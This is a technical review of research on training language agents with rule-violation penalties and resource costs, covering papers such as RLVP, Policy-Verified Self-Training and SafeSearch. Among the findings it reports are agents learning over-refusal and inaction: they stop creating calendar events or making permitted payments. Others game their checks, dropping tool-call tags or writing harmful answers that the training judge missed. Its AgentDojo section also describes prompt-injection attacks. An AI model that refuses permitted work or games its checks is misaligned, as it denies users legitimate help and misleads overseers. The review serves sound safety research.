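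Mistakes become visible later with software agents than with robots. When a robot arm misses a hole, the operator can react in under a second. But if the refund agent selects the wrong customer at step 2, the supervisor might not cancel the refund until step 12. Res-HIL would then penalize steps 9, 10 and 11, which may all have been correct given the earlier mistake. RLIF would penalize step 11, and the learning algorithm would need many similar cases to trace the problem back to step 2.

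A supervisor's judgment is also likely to be worse for software than for robots. A robot's operator can see whether the peg is in the hole, while the refund supervisor may have to rely on a summary that the agent wrote. In the walking experiment, the quality of the judge made the difference between a score of 103 and one of 34.

Scaling the penalty to the size of the correction carries over only partly to AI agents. If the supervisor changes a refund from $60 to $50, the $10 difference is a reasonable measure of the mistake. But changing which customer's account receives the refund has no comparable size, so the designer would have to decide how much worse it is to pay the wrong person than the wrong amount.

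The closest software equivalent is an agent that works on a screen while a person watches. If the person grabs the mouse as the agent clicks on the wrong customer, the takeover provides nearly the same information for training as an operator grabbing a robot's arm. A supervisor who reviews the day's refunds the next morning provides much less information, because nobody saw the mistake happen and the agent has since taken hundreds of other actions.

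## Language agents trained with penalties for rule violations

A rule checker examines each tool call separately, so it can locate violations of the rules it covers more precisely than a supervisor who reviews the day's refunds the next morning. If the refund agent pays before checking the customer's identity, the training software can attach a penalty to that payment, much as an operator's takeover marks the moment a robot arm starts to miss the hole.

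Researchers have trained language agents with penalties for rule violations since at least 2025, mostly using small open models and simulated tasks. Some use a checker program to decide what counts as a violation, and others use a judge model.

### When every attempt gets the same score

Many language agents now learn by group-relative training. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the training software scores each attempt. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, often divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

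If all the attempts in a group fail, they all earn 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group. It also learns nothing if they all succeed. Such groups are common early in training on hard tasks, when most attempts fail, and again once the agent has nearly mastered a task. *RLVP*, a July 2026 paper by Bojie Li of the company Pine AI and Noah Shi of the University of Washington, measured this on a chain of four file operations. With a reward for success alone, 65% of training steps used a group in which every attempt failed. DAPO, an earlier method, discards groups whose attempts all fail or all succeed and samples new ones. In this test it had to generate 5.6 times as many attempts, and the agent still learned nothing from 54% of the steps.

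A violation penalty can make the scores differ again. Suppose the refund agent attempts a case eight times and succeeds every time, but skips the identity check in five attempts. With λ = 0.5, those five earn 0.5 and the other three earn 1, for an average of about 0.69. Skipping the check now has an advantage of −0.19 and doing it has an advantage of +0.31. For the reward S − λV, the variance within a group is

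$$\mathrm{Var}(S) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(S,V)$$

When every attempt has the same outcome, Var(S) and the covariance are zero, so only differences in rule-following remain. On the file operations, adding a score for individual actions cut the share of wasted steps from 65% to 8%.

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel out the penalty weight λ. In the refund group, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the advantages become −0.77 and +1.29. They would be the same with λ = 0.01, because λ multiplies both the differences from the average and the standard deviation. A small λ therefore has a small effect only in groups where some attempts succeed and others fail. When every attempt fails, even a tiny λ has its full effect. Training then favors the attempts with the fewest violations, which include any where the agent did nothing and so broke no rules.

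### A second score for individual actions

Pine AI sells an agent that makes phone calls and handles customer-service disputes. Such an agent might settle more cases by calling people who have asked not to be called, or by phoning outside business hours. Li and Shi therefore keep the reward for success and add a second score for individual actions. A program checks each action against the situation just before it. If the action breaks a rule, the agent loses λ, and the training software applies this penalty only to the text the model generated for that action. If the action completes a step that the rules require, the agent gains β. The software normalizes the two scores separately before combining them, so that neither hides the other.

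The first experiments used simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. The rules included reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that had just been refused. Agents trained only on success broke rules in nearly every episode. When training also included the second score, violations fell to nearly zero and success stayed high, for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

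The more realistic test used Terminal-Bench, in which an agent types real shell commands inside an isolated container. The penalty applied to destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times under each reward, with a different random seed each time.

| | Success reward and penalty | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|
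| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Task success | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The drop in violations is much larger than the variation between runs, while the difference in success is well within that variation. The agent also took about three times as many productive actions, so it didn't avoid violations by doing less. But it solved only about a tenth of the tasks under either reward. A more capable agent will more often have to choose between following a rule and finishing the task, and this experiment can't show what it would do.

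#### Four design rules

From these experiments, *RLVP* derives four rules for designing a penalty:

- Penalize a specific action that a program can recognize, never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
- Keep the reward for success as the agent's main reason to act.
- Pair each penalty with a credit for the action the rule requires.
- Make sure that the agent sometimes takes the required action during training, and that it can't earn the credit or avoid the penalty by a trick.

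Another experiment shows why the agent must sometimes take the required action during training. To write to a protected file, the agent first had to read an access-control file and request access. If it skipped either step, the tool reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its instructions. Every method that relied only on rewards ended with zero success, while adding a single demonstration produced perfect success on new examples. For the same reason, if the refund agent never checked anyone's identity on its own, a penalty for skipping the check could only teach it to stop paying refunds.

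Li and Shi also trained a model with 8 billion parameters to fix real software bugs, a task far beyond its ability. With the success reward alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With added credits for running tests and editing code, and penalties for repeating failed commands, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Some of the increase was inevitable because the credits directly rewarded those actions, but the penalized behavior also became rarer. The agent still fixed no bugs, so scoring individual actions can make an agent's work more orderly without making it more successful.

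### The inaction trap in training runs

*RLVP* also includes the clearest demonstration of the inaction trap in a language model. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step of a proof. They tested five different rewards, with three training runs for each. One reward was only a penalty for steps that Lean rejected. In all three runs, success collapsed to essentially zero, because a model that attempts no steps incurs no penalty. When they added a credit for progress to the penalty, two runs collapsed and one reached perfect success. No run collapsed under the three rewards without a penalty. The results varied so much that the paper bases its conclusions only on which rewards avoided collapse, not on the exact success rates.

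Penalties can teach an agent to avoid risky actions entirely, even when the rules sound sensible. On airline tasks in the style of τ-bench, one set of penalties enforced general good habits, such as confirming before a risky call. Within a few rounds of training, the agent stopped making risky calls. Penalties based on the airline's own rules, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, didn't have this effect, but the agent never did better on average than one trained on success alone. In one comparison, success-only training raised the average reward from 0.09 to 0.50 in 20 rounds, while training with rules about which bookings and payment methods were allowed raised it from 0.10 to 0.35.

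This result is awkward for Li and Shi's main recommendation, which is to use penalties for rules that make no difference to success, because a success reward can't teach those. They explain the airline collapse by saying that the general habits had nothing to do with success. Their standard method includes the success reward, so keeping that reward apparently doesn't always prevent the trap. A designer would have to track how often the agent still takes the permitted version of each risky action.

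The evidence has other limits. Li and Shi used stand-in tasks because live phone calls are too slow and costly for repeated experiments, and they chose the rules by hand. Pine AI also has a commercial interest in the result. Li and Shi directed the work by voice, while a coding agent, Claude Code, did the planning, programming, experiments and writing. This makes small inconsistencies more worrying, though it isn't a reason to reject the results. For example, the heading of the figure for the simulated tasks gives three seeds, but the caption gives five.

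### Choosing examples instead of subtracting points

A designer can use a checker's verdicts without subtracting anything. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, defines a reward very similar to the ones above,

$$r = u - \lambda v$$

where u is 1 for success and v is the number of tool calls the checker would refuse. But Yu's method never trains on r directly. It uses u and v only to sort the agent's own attempts into good and bad examples.

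The tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office work. Some of the text the agent reads contains instructions planted by an attacker, a technique called prompt injection. The checker rejects, for example, a payment to someone the user never named and who has no past transactions with the account. In the first stage, Yu fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 158 of its own attempts that succeeded without a violation. The second stage used direct preference optimization, which takes two attempts at the same task and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In Yu's 113 pairs, the better attempt succeeded without a violation, and the worse one contained a violation and stopped right after the forbidden call.

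This approach avoids having to choose λ. Under the formula, a success without a violation earns 1 and any attempt with a violation earns at most 1 − λ, so every positive λ ranks each pair the same way. The weight would matter in comparing a success that broke a rule with a failure that broke none, but Yu never pairs those. However, the approach treats an attempt with ten violations as no worse than an attempt with one. Yu notes that a method that learns continuously from new attempts would use r itself, and leaves that for later work.

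The table gives results on new tasks under attack, in percent. The checker was switched off, so the agent could carry out forbidden calls. The three versions trained on pairs all started from the fine-tuned model and differed in how Yu chose the worse attempts.

| Training | Attempts with a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 12.4 | 35.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | 28.8 | 5.5 | 40.2 |
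| Pairs, worse attempts all contain a violation | 10.3 | 0.5 | 39.9 |
| Pairs, worse attempts are any failures | 20.2 | 1.2 | 45.1 |
| Pairs, worse attempts are failures without a violation | 31.9 | 6.5 | 41.0 |

These controls are good evidence that the checker's verdicts, rather than preference training in general, caused the improvement. The share of worse attempts that contained a violation was 0% in the last row and 55% in the row above it, and the agent's violations fell as this share rose. Fine-tuning on all successes left 30.8% of attempts with a violation. Fine-tuning on just the compliant successes helped only slightly more, because most successes were already compliant.

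The improvement partly carried over to new rules. When Yu trained an agent only on banking and travel, its violation rate on the office tasks fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. If the checker stays on after training, it steps in during 8.8% of attempts instead of 39.2%. However, the same checker was used to choose the training examples and count the violations, so the results show how well the agent learned the checker's version of the rules.

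#### Fewer violations because the agent does less

Yu reports that part of the gain came from the agent avoiding actions. On the travel tasks, completion fell from 33.3% to 16.7%, and the agent no longer completed any task that required it to change something. It stopped creating calendar events, even when users asked for them. On the banking tasks, permitted uses of the payment tool fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts.

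In a separate test, the agent faced 41 situations where its next call could go to a permitted or a forbidden target. Before training, it made the forbidden call in 56.1% of them, the permitted call in 19.5% and neither in 24.4%. After training, it never made the forbidden call, made the permitted call in 24.4% and made neither in 75.6%. Training therefore replaced most of the forbidden calls with no call.

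Yu's explanation is that the agent needs to see both permitted and forbidden uses of each risky tool. Otherwise, it can't learn whether the checker flags the tool itself or only a particular use of it. None of the compliant banking attempts in the training data used the payment tool, so the agent had little chance to learn when a payment was allowed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the data contained 25 legitimate calendar events and the agent still stopped creating them.

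The effect was stronger on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the agent made no changes to the database in 60 simulated conversations after preference training. It still passed 31.7% of them, compared with 21.7% before training, because some tasks correctly end with the database unchanged. An agent that stops making changes can therefore look both safer and more capable unless the tester also counts how often it acts.

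### Severity levels in Microsoft's toolkit

Companies can get software that penalizes agents for rule violations during training, but evidence that it works is harder to find. In the design note for Microsoft's toolkit, a critical violation ends the episode, while less severe ones only reduce the reward. The note lists compliant agents as an expected result but reports no experiment. Microsoft's *Tutorial 15 — RL Training Governance* shows an 84% success rate over 200 episodes, but this appears to be sample output for the code.

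The tutorial's training environment uses different default weights from the toolkit's main reward function. It subtracts 100 points for a critical violation, 50 for a high-severity one and 10 for a medium or low one. By default, it gives 1 point for an action that returns any result and another 10 for a successful step without a violation, and it deducts 0.1 for every step. According to the tutorial, an episode ends only after a critical violation or 100 steps. An agent could therefore earn about 1,090 points by making 100 harmless database queries, even if they helped no one.

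For early training, Microsoft recommends a "conservative" version of the main reward function, with penalties of 200 for critical violations and 100 for high-severity ones. But the example keeps the default minimum score of −100, so a success with a critical violation scores −100, almost the same as the −99 for a success with a high-severity one.

The normal weights cause a different problem in group-relative training. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at one task: four successes and three failures without violations, and one success with a critical violation. With the toolkit's bonus for clean runs, each clean success scores 6, each clean failure scores 5 and the attempt with the violation scores −99. After normalization, their advantages are +0.39, +0.36 and −2.65. The violation leaves the other seven attempts with almost equal advantages, so the agent learns very little about how to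 do the task. Normalizing the violation score separately, as Li and Shi do, would avoid this.

### Penalties set by a judge model

Many rules, such as a ban on harmful answers, are too vague for a short program to check, so *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model. Its agents answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. Searching made them more useful but less safe. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, a model with 7 billion parameters gave harmful answers 14.3% of the time without search and 27.3% of the time as a search agent. Training it only to answer factual questions correctly raised the search agent's rate to 36.3%.

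The agent's reward depends on the type of question. For a factual question, the agent gets 1 for the right answer. For a potentially harmful request, the judge first checks whether the answer is safe. An unsafe answer scores −1.5, and a safe one scores from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for a fully helpful reply. This gives the agent a reason to explain the law or suggest a harmless alternative rather than just refuse.

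The judge also scores each search query the agent writes for these requests. A safe query adds 0.01 and an unsafe one subtracts 0.035, with slightly smaller amounts for later queries. These scores are meant to stop the agent before it finds dangerous material and has to decide what to do with it.

The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Helpfulness is the judge's average score for safe answers on RRB, another collection of harmful requests. The last column shows correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions.

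| Training | Harmful on RRB | Harmful on StrongREJECT | Helpfulness | Correct on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 27.3% | 2.52 | 28.1% |
| Factual questions only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 2.55 | 38.3% |
| Full reward | 2.2% | 0.2% | 2.69 | 39.8% |
| No query score | 8.9% | 5.8% | 2.42 | 37.7% |
| No query score, safe answers all score the same | 3.0% | 0.2% | 1.84 | 37.0% |

The query score has a surprisingly large effect for its size. The penalty for an unsafe query is about 1/70 of the 2.5-point difference between an unsafe answer and a bare refusal. The timing of the penalty probably matters more than its size, as with the small takeover penalty that helped a robot arm learn to insert a peg. A harmful answer often begins with an unsafe search, and the query score penalizes that search directly.

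But the last row shows that a much simpler reward made the agent about equally safe. This reward gave every safe answer the same score, so the agent could avoid all risk by refusing outright, and its helpfulness fell to 1.84. The full reward's two additional terms mainly made the safe answers more useful.

Zhan and colleagues also tried filters in place of safety training. Skipping unsafe queries reduced the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT only from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents reduced it only to 35.2%. Blocking the searches wasn't enough because an agent can still write a harmful answer from harmless documents.

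### Training an agent to act, refuse or ask

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, combined a checker with a small trained classifier. They sorted requests into three types. The agent should carry out a harmless request at once, refuse a malicious one, and ask the user to confirm a sensitive one, such as deleting files. It earns a reward only if it does everything required for that type of request, so if it commits a violation, it loses the whole reward instead of a fixed number of points.

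Under this reward, the agent earns nothing if it asks before a harmless action or fails to ask before a sensitive one. During training, a program answers the agent's questions with a random yes or no, and the agent must act on the answer. A designer could likewise reward the refund agent for consulting a supervisor only when the shop's rules require it.

For malicious requests, a program first checked that the agent's output contained none of the tags that mark a tool call. The model learned to attempt tool calls without the tags. Sha and colleagues then added a classifier that checks whether the answer is a refusal, and required the agent to pass both tests.

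The next table compares models of two sizes before and after training on threats from both users and tools. ASB is a public set of mostly sensitive or malicious requests, and InjecAgent is a public test of attacks hidden in tool results. BFCL and BFCL-Live test whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. The researchers wrote the other two tests.

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 14B before | 14B after |
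|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB (higher is safer) | 15.3 | 50.1 | 31.9 | 43.5 |
| Own test of malicious requests (higher is safer) | 0.9 | 99.9 | 5.6 | 99.2 |
| InjecAgent (lower is safer) | 36.8 | 28.3 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| BFCL (higher is more capable) | 95.3 | 91.3 | 95.5 | 67.3 |
| BFCL-Live (higher is more capable) | 75.2 | 54.7 | 74.8 | 42.2 |
| Own test of ordinary tasks (higher is more capable) | 56.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 94.6 |

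On the two tests that the researchers wrote, the trained agents appear almost perfectly safe and better at ordinary work. The public tests show a moderate improvement in safety and a large loss of ability, especially for the bigger model. A likely reason for the difference is that the same language model wrote both the training requests and the malicious test requests, so the agent may have learned their style. The paper's claim that training preserves usefulness holds on its own test of ordinary tasks, but not on BFCL-Live.

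### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is when an agent refuses or avoids harmless requests. It resembles the inaction trap, except that the agent still handles requests that look safe enough. Yu's travel agent completed half as many tasks because of over-refusal, though the checker counted no violations. In a smaller model that Yu trained with the same method, violations fell from 37.3% to 10.2% and completed tasks fell from 48.6% to 38.0%.

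Zhan and colleagues measured over-refusal on 300 prompts from OR-Bench, whose requests sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. The untrained search agent refused 5.4% of them, and the one trained only on factual questions refused 1.0%. With the full safety reward, the rate was 12.1%, compared with 27.3% when every safe answer scored the same. Giving helpful answers a higher reward prevented over half of the refusals, but the agent still refused about twice as often as before training. Some of these cases are debatable. In one, the agent declined to explain how to imitate a dangerous chemical reaction for a video but offered safe alternatives.

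Sha and colleagues report no separate refusal rate. The drop from 74.8 to 42.2 on BFCL-Live could reflect refusals, unnecessary requests for confirmation and a loss of basic skill at calling functions. These problems need different solutions, but a single accuracy score can't separate them.

Research on chat models suggests that safety training doesn't have to cause over-refusal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, trained models that can look up safety rules before answering. A safe answer to a harmful request earns 1.5 points. When a request only sounds harmful, a safe answer earns 0.5 points and another 1.0 if it helps the user, so an unnecessary refusal loses two-thirds of the possible reward.

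| 8-billion-parameter model | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| After copying example answers | 97.2% | 15.0% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 99.0% | 4.3% |

Copying examples made the model safer but tripled its unnecessary refusals. Reinforcement learning then removed the extra refusals without making it less safe. A limitation is that the model that set the reward also scored the tests. Agents may also be harder to train this way because they can fail a harmless request by leaving out one step without saying so, as Yu's agent did with calendar events. A reward based only on refusals would not account for such omissions.

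### Checkers and judges compared

A checker works well for rules about the order of tool calls or the values passed to them. It can verify that the refund agent looked up the customer before paying, but not whether a customer's story justifies an exception, unless somebody turns that judgment into a precise rule. *RLVP* shows this limit in airline conversations that failed without breaking a programmed rule. The language model's own criticism predicted such failures with an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.23 for programmed rules. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a detector catches more failures and raises fewer false alarms.

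The judge, by contrast, rarely noticed when an agent had overwritten a file without reading it first, even when the prompt stated the rule against this. Larger models did no better. A program can easily catch this violation by recording which files the agent has read.

Some training methods don't penalize rule violations directly. *CARL* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a planning model for how much its output probabilities change when the constraints are deleted from its instructions. On TravelPlanner, a test of trip planning under budgets and other limits, adding this reward to the success reward raised the share of fully correct plans from 45.0% to 56.1%. But the added reward measures only sensitivity to the constraints. A model could earn it by responding to a budget with a more expensive trip, so the success reward has to rule that out.

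#### Mistakes

A checker makes the same mistake every time. In one of Yu's travel tasks, the user asked the agent to "add an event" to a calendar, but the checker rejected the action because "add" wasn't on its list of twelve words that count as a request. Such mistakes accounted for 26 of the 71 successful training attempts that the checker marked as violations. Training on these mistakes can teach an agent to avoid a legitimate action altogether, but they are easy to find. Yu recommends running the checker on the untrained agent's attempts and looking for rejected actions that the task required.

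Judges make less predictable mistakes. The judge in *SafeSearch* agreed with human labels on 89.1% of 192 answers. It is less clear how much such errors harm training. On tasks where the agent kept failing, Li and Shi used only penalties and compared a rule program with a model that judged its own attempts. The self-judge caught every violation, but about 6% of its alarms were false. Agents trained with the self-judge averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never succeeded, while those trained with the rule program averaged 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33.

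The paper's figures don't support its claim that the program was decisive in every run. Each average comes from three runs. The success rate has a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would give. The violation count has a standard deviation of 0.44, so at least one run must have ended with close to one violation per episode, about as many as with the self-judge. *SafeSearch* also shows that training with a judge can work when the judge is a separate model and the agent can earn a positive reward.

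#### Gaming

Agents can learn to satisfy either one without following the rule. In Sha's experiment, the checker looked for tags, and the model omitted them. Engineers can usually fix this kind of flaw once they notice it, because they can read both the checker and the agent's log.

A judge's weaknesses are harder to list, but a second judge can reveal them. When Zhan and colleagues rescored their agents with Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with human labels more often than the first judge, the trained agent scored considerably worse.

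| Harmful answers | Training judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, factual training only | 36.3% | 40.6% |
| StrongREJECT, full safety reward | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| WildTeaming, factual training only | 87.3% | 91.5% |
| WildTeaming, full safety reward | 1.9% | 15.7% |

WildTeaming consists of harmful requests disguised by tricks such as role-play. The second judge finds more harm from both agents, as a stricter judge would, but on WildTeaming the rate rises by about 4 points for the agent without safety training and by about 14 points for the agent with it. The safety-trained agent had probably learned to write some harmful answers that its training judge missed. Under the second judge, the reduction in harm is still large, at 79% to 85% across the three sets of harmful requests, but smaller than the paper's advertised reduction of more than 90%. The small gain in helpfulness on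 RRB also disappears.

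## Agents trained to use fewer resources

Most waste breaks no rule. If the refund agent looks up the same order six times, a rule checker finds no violation, but the shop pays for every lookup and the customer waits. A software agent can waste tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), tool calls, money, time or human attention, and one kind of waste often causes another. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-PO* that a tool call's result stays in the agent's context. The model processes it again on every later turn, so an early useless call makes the rest of the episode slower and more expensive.

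A reward for success alone gives the agent no reason to save resources. A refund earns a reward of 1 whether it takes 4 tool calls or 40. The agent benefits from any extra call that raises its chance of success, even by a hundredth of a percent, and loses nothing by making a useless one. Ye and colleagues used a judge model to review 221 attempts at GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches and other tools. By the judge's count, the agents could have skipped or merged 68% of their calls without losing any evidence for the answer. A model with 27 billion parameters was about as wasteful as one with 9 billion, which suggests that the problem isn't a lack of ability.

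An agent can learn to make fewer tool calls even when the reward doesn't penalize them. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model that uses image tools went from about 0.63 calls per example to between 0.10 and 0.12 during training, apparently without an explicit penalty. This can happen when the calls don't help much, but a designer can't count on it.

### Three ways to charge for resources

Suppose half of the refund agent's cases are easy and half are hard. The agent makes 4 tool calls on an easy case and succeeds 95% of the time. On a hard case, it makes 20 calls and succeeds 15% of the time. If it gives up immediately, it makes no calls and gets a reward of 0.

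With a fixed penalty κ per call, the reward is S − κC. At κ = 0.01, the expected reward is 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91 for an easy case and 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 for a hard one, so the agent maximizes its reward by giving up on every hard case. That is the right decision if a call really costs the shop a hundredth of what a refund is worth. But designers often choose κ just to discourage waste, and don't intend the agent to abandon hard cases. The agent also gets no practice at these cases. If practice would have raised its success rate to 50%, the expected reward for each would have been 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30.

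The second option is to penalize calls only when the task succeeds, which makes the reward S(1 − κC). Attempting a hard case now has an expected reward of 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12, so the agent attempts it. One more call lowers the expected reward by κ times the chance of success, which is 0.0095 in an easy case and 0.0015 in a hard one, so the agent saves calls mostly in cases where it usually succeeds. However, calls in failed attempts carry no penalty, so the agent has no reason to abandon a hopeless case after 10 calls rather than 100.

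The third is a budget, such as an average of 6 calls per case, enforced by a Lagrangian weight on calls that rises while the agent exceeds the budget. Attempting every case would take 12 calls on average. Within the budget, the agent does best by attempting all the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones, which completes 50.5% of all cases instead of 55%. The weight stays near 0.0075, where the expected reward for attempting a hard case equals the penalty for the calls it uses. A budget therefore also makes the agent skip hard cases, but it lets the designer set the average number of calls directly instead of guessing the right penalty per call.

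### A customer-service agent with a voucher budget

In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained an agent with a budget of this kind. Their system, InteractCS-RL, handles complaints about late, damaged or missing food. On each turn, the agent writes a reply and chooses whether to keep chatting or issue a voucher. To limit spending, it should issue vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations.

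A language model plays the customer, following profiles drawn from real service logs. Some customers cooperate, while others refuse to send photos and demand a full refund. The conversation ends when the customer is satisfied, refuses to go on or reaches 15 rounds. The score for each turn is

$$R_{\text{outcome}} + R_{\text{turn}} - \lambda D$$

where D is 1 if the agent issues a voucher on that turn and 0 otherwise. The outcome term is the simulated customer's satisfaction at the end. For the turn term, a judge model rates each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 on principles such as empathy and following the company's procedures. After each training step, the software adjusts λ according to how far the voucher rate is from the limit, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. The training software then normalizes the scores across all turns to get the advantages.

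The table shows results from the harder of two test settings, with 80 simulated customers and three runs. "Copied examples" means training on about 2,000 good conversations.

| Agent | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Finish rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.0% | 1.91 | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 76.7% | 1.96 | 89.6% |
| LongCat-Flash | 93.3% | 2.18 | 91.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, untrained | 37.9% | 1.88 | 76.2% |
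| Qwen-2.5-14B, copied examples | 45.0% | 2.15 | 99.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B, InteractCS-RL | 27.5% | 3.05 | 100.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, InteractCS-RL | 30.8% | 2.74 | 100.0% |

The trained 14B agent gave out the fewest vouchers and had the most satisfied customers. LongCat-Flash gave vouchers to nearly everyone but scored only 2.18 for satisfaction, so compensation alone doesn't satisfy these customers. The smaller trained agent went slightly over the limit in this setting and further over it in the easier one, at 34.6%.

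Gao and colleagues don't measure a resolution rate for the food complaints, although they claim high ones. The finish rate only measures whether the agent used the required output format and kept to hard rules such as one voucher per conversation. Satisfaction scores come from a simulated customer, although different models played the customer in training and testing. The closest measure to a resolution rate is task completion on τ²-bench, which doesn't involve the voucher budget. After training, the 14B agent completed 47.4% of retail tasks, up from 44.7%, and 28.0% of airline tasks, up from 16.0%.

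They also trained the 7B agent with different cost terms.

| Cost term | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed weight | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adjusting weight | 30.8% | 2.74 |

A simpler rule for adjusting the weight ended at 34.5%. The adjusting weight came closest to the limit, but the paper reports results for only one fixed weight, and a smaller fixed weight might have come just as close. The full method's satisfaction score varied by about 0.10 between test runs, so the scores are too close to rank the three methods with confidence.

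The untrained 7B model gave vouchers in 77.5% of conversations. Training without a cost term lowered this to 38.8%, so most of the reduction came from the rest of the training, perhaps because the judge model rewards following procedures. Adding the cost term lowered the rate by another eight percentage points.

The paper's introduction lists both drawn-out conversations and unnecessary compensation as waste, but the cost term counts only vouchers. An agent can therefore save money under this reward by taking up more of the customer's time.

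### Charging for tool calls

*Acting Less is Reasoning More* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents OTC, a method that penalizes extra tool calls only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer scores 0. A correct answer scores 1 if it matched the fewest calls used in any correct attempt so far at the same question, and less if it used more. If that minimum is at least one call, a correct answer that used twice as many scores 0.87.

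They also tried adding the score for tool use to the score for correctness instead of multiplying them. The model then earned more reward by making fewer calls, even when its answers were wrong. They report this in a footnote without numbers, but it matches what the fixed-penalty calculation predicts for hard cases.

The next table compares OTC with agents trained by the same algorithm on correctness alone. In the first four rows, the agents answer factual questions with a search tool, and in the last two they solve problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with a tool that runs code.

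| Test and model size | Calls without a price | Calls with OTC | Accuracy without a price | Accuracy with OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 3B | 1.74 | 1.01 | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| Natural Questions, 7B | 3.28 | 1.04 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| HotpotQA, 3B | 1.72 | 1.03 | 27.9% | 26.0% |
| HotpotQA, 7B | 3.74 | 1.46 | 38.0% | 38.3% |
| AIME 2024, 1.5B | 2.2 | 1.1 | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| AIME 2024, 7B | 2.1 | 0.7 | 36.7% | 36.7% |

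The larger models saved more and lost almost no accuracy. With a second training algorithm, accuracy rose in all four search comparisons. Not all of the saving is due to the reward, because Wang and colleagues also instructed the search agent to call tools only when necessary.

*AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, criticizes OTC for a 14.2% drop in accuracy. That seems to be the relative drop from 23.3% to 20.0% on AIME. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the drop amounts to one problem, and *AdaTIR*'s own gain of 6.6 points on the same test amounts to two.

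#### When the calls disappear

OTC can still produce an agent that stops using tools. When Ye and colleagues reimplemented it on GAIA-style questions, their 27B model averaged 0.01 tool calls per attempt after step 300, though the 4B and 9B models didn't collapse. They attribute this kind of collapse to two causes. First, a reward that penalizes calls but not missing evidence encourages guessing without tools. Second, once every attempt in a group makes the same number of calls, the penalty no longer affects their advantages. They also object that OTC's standard changes during training, because each shorter correct attempt makes it stricter for later ones.

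The CARE-PO method sets a budget for each question before training. A judge model reduces a successful recorded attempt to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the budget. Three settings control how strongly resource use affects the score. At the middle setting, a success that finds all the evidence and uses exactly its budget scores 1. Using half the budget scores 1.23, and using double scores 0.62. Every success scores at least 0.5 and every failure scores less, so the agent can't gain by giving up a correct answer to save calls. Repeated calls count twice, and missing evidence also lowers the score.

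A tag in the prompt lets the user choose between low and high effort. At low effort, the 27B agent's calls on GAIA fell from 10.7 to 5.2 per question, and its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. The 9B agent's calls fell from 8.3 to 3.4, and its success rate stayed about the same. On four sets of shorter questions, however, the 9B agent became less accurate at both settings, probably because there was less waste to remove.

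More than half of the 9B agent's saving on GAIA came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call limit, and almost all of those attempts had failed. OTC gives the agent no reason to shorten them, because a wrong answer earns a reward of 0 however many calls the agent makes.

Smaller experiments also reduced resource use without a loss of accuracy. *ToolSciVer* (2026) added OTC's efficiency term to the reward of a model that checks scientific claims. This cut the model's tool calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and halved the length of its answers, while accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on two tests. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reports 18% to 25% fewer tool calls and better answers from a penalty that depends on difficulty. That method also encourages attempts without tools, so the penalty may not be the only cause of these results.

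### Limits on reasoning length

Many language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and every token costs money and time. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5B model to keep to a length that the user states in the prompt. The first version of the reward is

$$S - 0.0003 \times |\text{requested length} - \text{actual length}|$$

so a correct answer that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. This is a fixed price, but it doesn't reward giving up. If the user asks for 2,000 tokens and the model quits after 100, it loses 0.57. It also has to use all 2,000 tokens on an easy problem.

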